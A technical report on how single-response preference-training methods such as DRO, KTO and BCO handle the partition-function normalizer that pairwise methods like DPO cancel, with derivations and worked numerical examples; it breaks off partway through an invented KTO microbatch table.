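# The Partition-Function Problem in Training Language Models on Single-Response Rewards

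## Where the normalizer comes from and why pairs cancel it

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to favor responses that people rate well. The second stage uses a number, called the reward, for how good a response is. One family of methods trains the model on rewards directly. These methods divide the model's probability for a response by the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it, and adjust the model until the logarithm of this ratio matches the reward, up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. The constant comes from a normalizer, also called the partition function, and computing it exactly would require a sum over every response the model could write. When a method learns from two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels because it is the same for both. Methods that learn from one response at a time need something in its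 place, and choosing what to use is the partition-function problem.

Single-response methods train on feedback logs. A user types a prompt, the model answers, and the user clicks thumbs-up, thumbs-down or (far more often) nothing. Each labelled record holds one prompt, one response and one label, with no second response to compare against the first. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source training tool, illustrates the format with the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue." and the label True.

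Researchers care about such records because pairs are expensive. Someone, usually a paid rater, has to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, while users leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for free. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adds that comparing gets harder as models improve, since the rater then has to choose between two strong answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls yes/no labels "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences.

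User feedback is abundant in total, but any one message rarely receives it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with production traffic from Meta's AI chatbot, where about 0.1% of the model's messages got the heart-emoji reaction they wanted to learn from. They built a training set of a million records by oversampling the hearts to 10% of it. A label of 0 in that set meant only that the user had left no heart. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, fits similar classifiers to thumbs-up clicks and other user signals. Both projects used these signals indirectly, training a separate classifier on the log and using its predictions to help judge new responses. *CharacterFlywheel* leaves open how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning. The direct method skips the classifier and applies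 each label to the language model's own probabilities, which introduces the normalizer.

### The objective and its optimum

Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x,y) for the reward. A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. Training starts from a frozen model, the reference policy π_ref, which has usually been through a round of imitating good example answers. The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work on human feedback, is to maximize for each prompt

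E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π, and the positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The penalty does real work. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, even when the runner-up is nearly as good. With it, the optimum is a reweighted version of the reference policy:

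π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Dividing by the normalizer, Z(x), makes these products add up to 1.

The proof that no policy does better is short, and what follows is a light rearrangement of the one that Rafailov and colleagues give. Take logarithms in the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

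r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put the right-hand side into the objective in place of r. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. (The argument lets π be any distribution whatever. A neural network of finite size can only get close.)

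The same calculation shows that β log Z(x) is the highest value of the objective (average reward minus penalty) that any policy can reach on the prompt. We call it the prompt constant and write it as V*(x) = β log Z(x), after the value function in reinforcement learning, which measures how well one can do from a given starting point. V*(x) lies between the reference policy's average reward on the prompt and the highest reward available there. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the highest reward when β is small.

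The sum in Z(x) runs over every response because probabilities must total one. Raising the probability of one response means lowering that of others, and the right amount depends on how good all the others are. Korbak and colleagues read the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and Z as the constant that makes the posterior a proper distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different responses of twenty tokens alone, and a record in a thumbs-up log supplies one term of the sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, attribute the normalizer's reputation for being intractable to this sum.

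### The score and the constant

One more definition makes the rest easier to follow. The score of a response is

s(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π_θ is the model in training. Many papers call it the implicit reward. It equals zero for every response when training starts, because the two models are then the same, and it turns positive for responses that have become more likely. At the optimum, the equation for the reward reads

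r(x,y) = s(x,y) + V*(x).

So the score matches the reward except for an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt. Because both models' probabilities sum to 1, the average of exp(s/β) under the reference policy must equal 1 on every prompt throughout training. Rewards don't have to meet this constraint, and V*(x) is the resulting offset.

A small example shows how much the constant can vary. Let β = 1, let good responses earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, and take three prompts that differ only in how often the reference policy gives a good response.

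| Good responses under the reference policy | V*(x) | Optimal score, good response | Optimal score, bad response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.93 | 1 |

How much a thumbs-up should change the policy depends heavily on the prompt. On the hard prompt, the optimal policy makes a good response 2.3 times as likely as before. On the easy prompt, it makes a good response only about 7% more likely, because nearly everything the model writes there is already good and the bad answers have little probability to give up. A single record doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two cases. But pairwise methods use only the last column, which is the same in every row.

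### Subtracting two responses

Take two responses to the same prompt and subtract one reward equation from the other:

r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) = s(x,y_1) − s(x,y_2).

V*(x) appears in both terms of the subtraction, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute. Both responses must share a prompt, because with different prompts x and x′ the difference V*(x) − V*(x′) remains.

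Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts this equation to use. Its data are triples of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The model depends on rewards only through their difference, so scores can stand in for rewards, and maximum likelihood gives the loss

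L_DPO = −log σ(s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l)),

averaged over the data. There is no reward model to train and no need to sample from the language model during training. The gradient raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the scores currently rank the wrong way round. In the DPO paper's test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of the day.

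The normalizer cancels in any pairwise loss, meaning any loss on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, whether or not it is logistic. Richemond and colleagues list several methods whose losses differ only in the function they apply to z = s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l): log(1 + e^(−z)) for DPO, max(0, 1 − z) for SLiC, and (z − 1)² for IPO. The normalizer also cancels in rankings of more than two responses, as long as all of them answer the same prompt.

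The subtraction discards the individual rewards, which could be used to see when both responses in a pair are worth learning from. Matrenok and colleagues give the example of a pair in which both responses are better than what the model currently writes. A pairwise loss still treats one of them as the loser, and an update toward the winner can make a good response less likely.

### What adding a constant does to the reward

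The information lost is exactly the reward's level on each prompt. Adding an arbitrary amount h(x) to the reward of every response to x multiplies both the numerator of π*(y|x) and every term of Z(x) by exp(h(x)/β), so the optimal policy does not change. V*(x) rises by h(x), which cancels the change in r and leaves every optimal score the same. Reward differences also stay the same, and so do all preference probabilities.

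Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by such an h(x) as equivalent, and they prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that a score can represent, the one with Z(x) = 1, or equivalently V*(x) = 0, on every prompt. DPO can therefore ignore the level without restricting which preferences it can fit. It also follows that no number of comparisons within prompts can reveal the level of the rewards behind them, which is harmless for DPO.

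The level of the reward matters for a pointwise loss, which is computed on one response at a time. If the reward rises by h(x) and the method's stand-in for V*(x) rises by the same amount, nothing changes. If the stand-in stays fixed, the target for the score shifts by h(x). Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from yes/no labels. When the level that KTO compares rewards against is fixed, two equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy and the same preferences but to different values in KTO's sense, which are the quantities its loss adds up. They offer this as a possible reason why KTO's lead over DPO is larger when people judge the responses than when a language model does. The result is also a warning that the outcome of a pointwise loss can depend on a constant that has no effect on the optimal policy.

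### Two pointwise forms, and their signs

There are two ways to turn r = s + V* into a loss on single-response data, and the constant V* remains in both. The offset, V(x), is whatever number a method uses in place of V*.

One way is regression. Subtract the offset from the reward and fit the score to the result by least squares:

(r(x,y) − V(x) − s(x,y))².

Richemond and colleagues use this loss in Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), writing τ instead of β. Matrenok and colleagues start from the same expression with V*(x) in it, and they call r − V* the "calibrated target". At the optimum, r = s + V* holds for every response, regardless of its source. A big advantage is that the data can therefore be off-policy, meaning that the responses need not come from the model being trained and can be taken from an old log.

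The other way is classification, which treats the reward as the log-odds of a thumbs-up, so a user approves of a response with probability σ(r(x,y)). Substituting for r gives the classifier's logit, s(x,y) + V(x). The loss is −log σ(s + V) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(−(s + V)) for a thumbs-down.

The two forms give V*(x) different values on the same logged data because they put the reward on different scales. If 80% of users would approve of a response, regression on 0/1 labels treats its reward as 0.8, while classification treats it as log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. V*(x) therefore stays between 0 and 1 under regression but can be far below zero under classification. For example, if every response to a prompt had the 0.1% chance of a heart that Han and colleagues saw across Meta's traffic, classification would treat every reward as about −6.9, and V*(x) would also be about −6.9. The correct scores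 would all be zero, since no response is better than any other.

Signs often cause confusion here because papers put the offset on different sides. BCO, the method from *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), subtracts a reward shift δ from the score before classifying. KTO subtracts its reference point z_0 from the log-ratio, log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], before multiplying by β. The table translates the expressions for a thumbs-up record.

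| Method | As its paper writes it | In terms of s | Offset that would agree with r = s + V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | r − V − τ · log-ratio | r − V − s | V = V* |
| BCO | σ(score − δ) | σ(s − δ) | δ = −V* |
| KTO | σ(β(log-ratio − z_0)) | σ(s − βz_0) | z_0 = −V*/β |

The last column shows only where the constant appears. BCO and KTO derive δ and z_0 by other reasoning, and neither method is designed to compute −V*. Papers can differ in the constant's scale as well as its sign. *DISA* (2026) squares the expression g + log π_θ − log π_ref − βr, where β multiplies the reward and so corresponds to 1/β here. Its learned g stands for log Z(x), or V*(x)/β in this report's notation, and has a plus sign because it is on the policy's side of the equation. Richemond and colleagues set r − V equal to the score in their main text, but an appendix inconsistently opens with the score minus V equal to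 r, which reverses the sign of V. From here on, this report adds V*(x) to the score or subtracts it from the reward.

A wrong offset shifts the target for every response to a prompt, and methods differ mostly in how they try to avoid this. KTO estimates a KL divergence from the training batch, and BCO keeps one running number for all prompts. DRO trains a second network to predict V*(x), as *FlowRL* (2025) does for Z itself. Sampling methods average exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value.

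## What a wrong prompt constant does to training

Take the squared loss, (r − V − s)², and put a fixed number c(x) where V*(x) belongs. Training then tries to bring each score to r(x,y) − c(x). A score is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, so this amounts to a target for the probability itself:

target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − c(x))/β).

With c(x) = V*(x), the targets are the optimal policy's probabilities, and they add up to 1. With any other c(x), they add up to

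Z(x) exp(−c(x)/β) = exp((V*(x) − c(x))/β).

This sum, the implied total, is above 1 if the offset is too low and below 1 if the offset is too high. In both cases no policy can meet all the targets, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

The error in the offset is divided by β, so a small β magnifies it. At β = 0.1, an offset that is 0.1 too low gives an implied total of 2.7. At β = 0.01, the same error gives a total of about 22,000.

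The effects of a wrong prompt constant are easiest to see with the squared loss because it gives every response a finite target. KTO's loss is bounded and has no finite target, so the arithmetic below doesn't apply to it directly.

### One offset for two prompts

Suppose β = 0.5, a good response earns a reward of 1, and a bad one earns 0. The reference policy gives a good response 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. The normalizers are 0.9e² + 0.1 = 6.75 and 0.1e² + 0.9 = 1.64, so V* is 0.955 on the easy prompt and 0.247 on the hard one. The optimal policy gives a good response 98.5% of the time on the easy prompt and 45.1% on the hard one.

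Suppose a developer uses one offset for both prompts and happens to pick 0.601, the average of the two correct values. The table shows the factor by which training should multiply each response's reference probability and the factor that the shared offset gives.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factor, good response | 1.09 | 4.51 |
| Correct factor, bad response | 0.15 | 0.61 |
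| Factor with the shared offset, good response | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Factor with the shared offset, bad response | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Implied total with the shared offset | 2.03 | 0.49 |

The shared offset erases the difference between the prompts: a good answer gets a factor of 2.2 on both.

With a real log, training can usually reach the easy prompt's targets even though their implied total is 2.03. The log holds only one of an astronomical number of possible responses to the prompt, and a response with a probability of one in a billion can double in probability without taking a noticeable share of the total. As a result, training reinforces good answers to easy prompts far too strongly and good answers to hard prompts too weakly.

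With rewards of 0 and 1, at least the first update goes in the right direction. Scores start at zero, so a response becomes more likely if r − c is positive and less likely if it is negative. Any offset c between 0 and 1 therefore makes responses with reward 1 more likely and those with reward 0 less likely. Matrenok and colleagues describe the constant as a threshold in this sense. With graded rewards, a wrong threshold can reverse the sign. For example, a rare partial-credit answer to the hard prompt with a reward of 0.4 is above the correct threshold of 0.247 and should become more likely, but the shared offset of 0.601 makes it less likely.

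### Which way the success rate moves

The policy that training produces depends on which responses are in the data. To simplify the calculation, we group all the good responses to a prompt into one outcome and all the bad ones into another, so only the model's success rate can vary. The next table gives the success rate that minimizes the squared loss with the shared offset.

| Responses in the data | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
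|---|---|---|
| Good only | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Bad only | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Both, in the reference policy's proportions | 0.975 | 0.715 |
| (Optimal policy, for comparison) | 0.985 | 0.451 |

If the log for the hard prompt contains only the good response, that response's target probability is 0.1 × 2.22 = 0.22. The loss is zero at that point, and the remaining 0.78 goes to the bad response, which is absent from the log. Training therefore raises the success rate from 10% to 22%, when it should have more than quadrupled it.

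Next, suppose the data contain both outcomes in the reference policy's proportions, 10% good and 90% bad. With q for the success rate, the loss is

0.1 × (0.399 − 0.5 log(q/0.1))² + 0.9 × (−0.601 − 0.5 log((1−q)/0.9))².

The targets are now 0.22 for the good response and 0.27 for the bad one. They add up to 0.49, but the two probabilities must sum to 1, so the remaining 0.51 must be divided between them. Bad responses make up 90% of the data, so missing their target raises the loss much more than missing the target for good responses. Nearly all of the remaining probability therefore goes to the good response. The loss is lowest at about q = 0.715, with the bad response at 0.285, close to its target.

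So the same wrong constant on the same prompt can cut the success rate to half the optimum or push it far above the optimum. The easy prompt has the opposite error, an offset that is too low, and its results are closer together because there is little room above 0.9. With both outcomes in the data, its success rate is about 0.975, which is below the optimum.

In all six results, an offset that is too high pushes the policy away from whatever responses the data contain, and one that is too low pulls it toward them. With the correct offset, every row would show the optimal policy's success rate, because r = s + V* holds for each response separately.

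A real language model can produce many more responses than the two in this example. When a log contains one good response to a hard prompt and the offset is too high, the missing probability can go to any other response, good or bad. The loss doesn't determine which, so the result depends on how the network generalizes.

### The policy that a wrong offset produces

For the general case, Richemond and colleagues (Proposition 1) hold V(x) fixed at a possibly wrong value, minimize the squared loss over policies, and ask how far the resulting policy π_V is from the optimal policy π*. The training responses came from the distribution μ(y|x), and the residual e(x,y) = r − V − s is the amount by which a score misses its target.

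The derivation begins with a small change to the probability of one response. Raising π(y|x) slightly raises the score by β/π(y|x) per unit, which changes the loss by −2β μ(y|x) e(x,y)/π(y|x). At the minimum this rate must be the same for every response to the prompt, since otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would lower the loss. Therefore

μ(y|x) e(x,y) = π_V(y|x) d(x)

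for some number d(x) that depends only on the prompt. Summing both sides over all responses shows that d(x) is the average residual in the data. Richemond and colleagues write it as V^π(x) − V(x), where V^π(x) is the data average of r − s, the offset that would best fit the policy π. Solving for the residual and rearranging gives

π_V(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x,y) − (π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)) d(x)]/β).

This is the formula for the optimal policy with a distorted reward. It defines π_V only implicitly, because π_V appears on both sides. The distortion is proportional to π_V/μ, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the data.

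On the hard prompt, with both outcomes in the data, d is about −0.08. The trained policy gives a good response 7.15 times as often as it appears in the data, so the reward for a good response effectively rises by 0.58. It gives a bad response only 0.32 times as often, so the reward for a bad response effectively rises by 0.03. The gap between the two rewards grows from 1 to about 1.56, so the success rate overshoots. On the easy prompt, d is about 0.33, and the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.73.

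An equal rise in every reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but this distortion differs from response to response.

The proposition also bounds the damage. For every response,

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |d(x) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|.

To see why, subtract the optimal score, r − V*, from the score of π_V:

β log(π_V/π*) = V* − V − (π_V/μ) d.

Averaging this over the data and using the result to eliminate V* leaves

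log(π_V/π*) = A(x) + (d/β)(1 − π_V/μ),

where A(x) is the data average of the left-hand side. Let ε be the largest absolute value that the last term takes. If A were greater than ε, the log-ratio would be positive for every response, and π_V would give every response more probability than π* does. Both sum to 1, so that is impossible. The same argument rules out A below −ε. Each of the two terms is therefore at most ε in size, which accounts for the 2 in the bound.

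On the hard prompt, the bound is about 2.0. The largest actual log-ratio, for the bad response, is 0.66 in absolute value, well within the bound.

Richemond and colleagues conclude that π_V is close to π* when V is close to π_V's own value function. This holds as long as the ratio π_V/μ stays moderate. If the policy can produce a response that the data source never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A thumbs-up log comes close to this situation because it contains only one response per prompt. Those responses may still come from a distribution with wide coverage, which helps on average over many similar prompts.

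### Why fresh samples make the constant harmless

When μ = π_V, the ratio in the formula for π_V is 1 for every response. The distortion is then the same for all responses, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, leaving π*. A wrong constant therefore does no lasting harm in on-policy training, where the training responses always come from the model's current policy.

Reinforcement learning has a standard argument for the same conclusion. With the sampling distribution held fixed, gradient descent on half the squared loss moves the parameters in the direction

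β E_μ[(r − V − s) ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

The offset contributes −βV(x) E_μ[∇log π_θ(y|x)]. If μ = π_θ, the expectation is Σ_y π_θ ∇log π_θ = ∇Σ_y π_θ = ∇1 = 0. An offset with this property is called a baseline and is used only to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that the baseline may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the sampled response given the prompt.

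On-policy methods can therefore use an inaccurate constant, though it makes the gradient noisier. REINFORCE++, a variant of the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, subtracts the average reward of the whole batch from every reward, regardless of prompt. *BASIS* (2026) points out that this average may be a poor estimate of any one prompt's value.

Off-policy, E_μ[∇log π_θ] is generally not zero, and Richemond and colleagues warn that V is then no longer just a baseline. This expectation is the direction that ordinary supervised fine-tuning would take on the same data, making every logged response more likely whatever its reward. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the supervised fine-tuning gradient. Raising the baseline subtracts it, so the model unlearns the logged responses. These two effects explain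 the rule about pushing and pulling.

Suppose the policy has reached its correct success rate of 45.1% on the hard prompt, while the data still contain 10% good responses. Imitating the data would lower the log-odds of success, with a gradient of 0.10 − 0.451 = −0.351. The shared offset is 0.354 too high, so training subtracts 0.354 times this gradient, a push of about +0.12 toward an even higher success rate. There was no such push at the start of training, because the policy still equalled the reference policy that had produced the data. The constant began to matter as the policy moved away from the reference and the data became off-policy.

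Cao and colleagues also prove a more general result about a broad family of policy-gradient updates on data from another policy. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is a stationary point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged, only if one of two conditions holds at the optimum. Either the update weights each whole response in proportion to π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), or its baseline equals V*(x) on every prompt. Without the KL penalty, only the weighting option remains.

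The weights are not much use for long responses. Each one is a product of as many ratios as the response has tokens, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the same problem with ratios for whole responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses truncated weights and drops the KL penalty. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) instead omit the weights and stress the need for the right baseline. With a log of thumbs-up clicks, the developer may also be unable to compute the weights, because they require the probabilities under the policy that wrote the responses. For a squared loss on such a log, the remaining option is to use V*(x) as the prompt constant.

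### A badly wrong constant that worked

On-policy training can tolerate a wrong prompt constant, as one experiment shows. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models on math problems with the same squared loss, using one fresh response per prompt and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They estimate V*(x) beforehand from eight reference responses, but they use β = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for training.

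These two settings need very different constants. On a prompt where the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, V* is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001. Using 0.25 at β = 0.001 gives an implied total of about 10^326, and targets like that would be absurd on a fixed log.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the MATH dataset with this method, nonetheless scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test. The model scored 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO, which samples a group of responses per prompt and compares each with the group's average. Training took 11 hours with this method and about 20 with either of the others.

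Brantley and colleagues motivate their loss by noting that π* minimizes it under any data distribution when the estimate equals V*. With mismatched values of β, the estimate doesn't equal V*, so this property can't explain why the loss still works. The on-policy argument explains it better. Because the model generates each batch itself, the offset acts as a baseline and its error mostly averages out.

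The prompt constant still had some influence on training. When Brantley and colleagues lowered the β used for the estimate step by step from infinity to 1/8, which moves the offset from the samples' average reward toward their highest, both the training reward and the MATH500 score improved. They suspect that going below 1/8 would make the offset too optimistic for the model to reach. Some sensitivity is expected, because a different baseline changes the noise in the gradient, and taking several gradient steps on one batch makes that batch slightly off-policy.

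### Setting the offset low on purpose

On logged data, an offset that is too low is often safer than one that is too high. Arnal and colleagues (2025) study off-policy REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline. Lowering the baseline puts more emphasis on high-reward responses, and raising it penalizes low-reward ones more heavily. They prove that the policy improves when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward.

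That setting has no KL penalty, but Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training with one. A lower baseline adds imitation, which keeps the policy close to responses whose rewards are in the data. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this pessimism, meaning that the learner avoids options that look good only because nobody has tried them. Cao and colleagues' guarantee needs data that cover every policy the model could represent when the baseline is correct, but with a slightly lower baseline it compares the trained policy with any single policy that the data cover well.

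A shared constant doesn't provide this protection on every prompt. Cao and colleagues use several responses per prompt to compute the right baseline for each one, then subtract a small amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. A shared constant is too low on easy prompts, which encourages imitation where the model already does well, and too high on hard ones, which pushes probability toward untested responses.

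A developer could lower the shared constant until it is too low for every prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, that means an offset of 0, or close to it if the log contains prompts that the model almost never gets right. But at an offset of 0, the target score for a bad response is also 0, so a thumbs-down only trains the model to keep that response as likely as it was under the reference policy, and much of the information in the negative labels is lost.

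### When one constant is good enough

Richemond and colleagues note that a single constant recovers the optimal policy if V* is the same on every prompt. How close real prompts come to this depends on the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the normalizer has a simple formula. A share p of the reference policy's responses contributes exp(1/β) each, and the rest contribute 1, so

Z = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1).

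Z depends on the prompt only through p, the reference policy's success rate. At β = 0.1, V* is 0.99 for p = 0.9, 0.77 for p = 0.1, 0.31 for p = 0.001, and 0 for p = 0. When p is well above exp(−1/β), about 0.00005 here, V* is approximately 1 + β log p.

The effect of an error in the constant depends on its size relative to β, so using 0.88 for both of the first two values can matter even though they are close. The table repeats the two-prompt comparison at three values of β, each time with an offset halfway between the two correct constants.

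| β | V* at p = 0.9 | V* at p = 0.1 | Implied total, p = 0.9 | Implied total, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

As β falls, the two constants move closer together, but the ratio between the implied totals grows toward the ratio of the success rates, which is 9 in this case.

For prompts that differ this much in difficulty, a shared constant is accurate mainly when the optimal policy is close to the reference policy. At β = 5, for example, the constant causes almost no error, but the optimal policy raises the success rate on the hard prompt only from 10% to 12%.

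The worst case is a prompt that the reference policy never gets right. All its responses have a reward of 0, so V* = 0 and the correct scores are all 0. Suppose β = 0.1 and the developer uses 0.77, the right constant for a prompt with p = 0.1. The target probability of every logged response to the impossible prompt is then about 1/2,200 of its reference probability. Training makes the model less likely to write its usual responses, although no other response would be better. Removing such prompts is a simple precaution when reference samples are available. Brantley and colleagues tried this in their on-policy setting by dropping problems on which all eight samples were wrong. Training time fell by 28%, and the MATH500 score rose slightly.

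A shared constant can therefore work when the prompts have similar success rates or when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards. Richemond and colleagues scaled the rewards to a variance of 1 across the dataset and used β = 1 by default, so their experiments are nearer to the second case. When they replaced DRO's separate learned values with a single value per batch, a language-model judge preferred the trained model to its starting point 72.1% of the time, down from 76.6%. We can infer little from this modest loss about training at β = 0.1 or below, where the same spread in V* would distort the targets far more.

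## KTO's reference point and its batch estimate

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) has no target score, so a wrong offset affects it differently than it affects the squared loss. In KTO, the offset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call the reference point and write as z_0, changes only the size of an update. The label alone determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (2.25 times as heavily for the median person in their experiments with gambles). In KTO, the outcome is a response, the log-ratio replaces the dollar amount, and the reference point is what a person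 would expect from the model on average.

### The loss and its gradient

For a thumbs-up record, the KTO loss is

λ_D [1 − σ(s(x,y) − βz_0)],

and for a thumbs-down record it is

λ_U [1 − σ(βz_0 − s(x,y))].

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and a developer can change them to emphasize one label. The logistic function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original power function, which is numerically unstable in training.

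Let u = s(x,y) − βz_0 be the distance of the score from the reference point. The gradient of the loss on one record is then

∓ λ β w(u) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where w(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)),

with a minus sign and λ_D for a thumbs-up, and a plus sign and λ_U for a thumbs-down. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of every response with a thumbs-up and lowers that of every response with a thumbs-down. The gradient weight w(u) is 0.25 at u = 0, about 0.20 at u = ±1, 0.10 at ±2 and 0.02 at ±4.

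The log loss, −log σ(u), gives a thumbs-up a weight of 1 − σ(u), which stays near 1 when the model has made an approved response much less likely. KTO's weight instead goes to zero, as it does when the response has become much more likely, so training mostly ignores the records that conflict most with the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because user feedback is noisy and some of those records have the wrong label. They also acknowledge that KTO can ignore records that are hard but correct, and they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data as a remedy. Because the records KTO ignores are those far from z_0, an error in z_0 changes which ones they are.

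### What the exact reference point would do

Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reference point for a prompt as

z_0(x) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The reference point is the average log-ratio over responses that the current model would write to the same prompt. Multiplied by β, it is the model's average score for that prompt, so u is a response's score relative to that average.

At the optimal policy π*, every score equals r(x,y) − V*(x). Averaging over responses from π* gives

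β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_π*[r] − V*(x),

and subtracting this from the score gives

s(x,y) − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = r(x,y) − E_π*[r].

V*(x) cancels, which removes Z(x). The remaining expression measures how much better the response is than the optimal policy's average response to that prompt. The table shows its value for the easy and hard prompts from before, with β = 0.5 and rewards of 0 and 1.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
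|---|---|---|
| Prompt constant V* | 0.955 | 0.247 |
| Mean reward of the optimal policy | 0.985 | 0.451 |
| Exact z_0 at the optimum, in nats | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| u for a good response | 0.015 | 0.549 |
| u for a bad response | −0.985 | −0.451 |

(A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.)

With the exact KL, the normalizer cancels in KTO as it does in DPO, because both methods subtract a score for the same prompt. DPO subtracts the score of one rejected response, and KTO subtracts the average score of everything the model might write.

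This also fits the earlier condition z_0 = −V*/β for agreement with r = s + V*. Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we can choose the constant that makes the optimal policy's mean reward zero. Then −V*(x) equals β KL(π* ‖ π_ref), and the two expressions for z_0 are equal.

### The batch estimate

Computing the exact KL would mean sampling responses from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a substitute that needs only the logged responses. It works on a microbatch, the small group of records that a device processes together. The procedure shifts the responses by one place, so that each prompt x_i gets the response y_j that belongs to the next prompt, and the last prompt gets the first response. Then it averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

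ẑ_0 = max(0, (1/m) Σ_i log[π_θ(y_j|x_i)/π_ref(y_j|x_i)]).

All m records in the microbatch share the estimate ẑ_0. KTO does not backpropagate through it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say makes training more stable.

Here is an invented microbatch of four.

| Prompt | Response borrowed from | log π_θ | log π_ref | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bread recipe | Prompt 2 | −81.0 | −84.0 | 3.0 |
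| 2. Python bug | Prompt 3 | −120.5 | −119.5 | −1.0 |
| 3. History of Peru | Prompt 4 | −64.0 | −66.5 | 2.5 |
| 4. Birthday poem | Prompt 1 | −95.0 | −94.5 | −0.5 |

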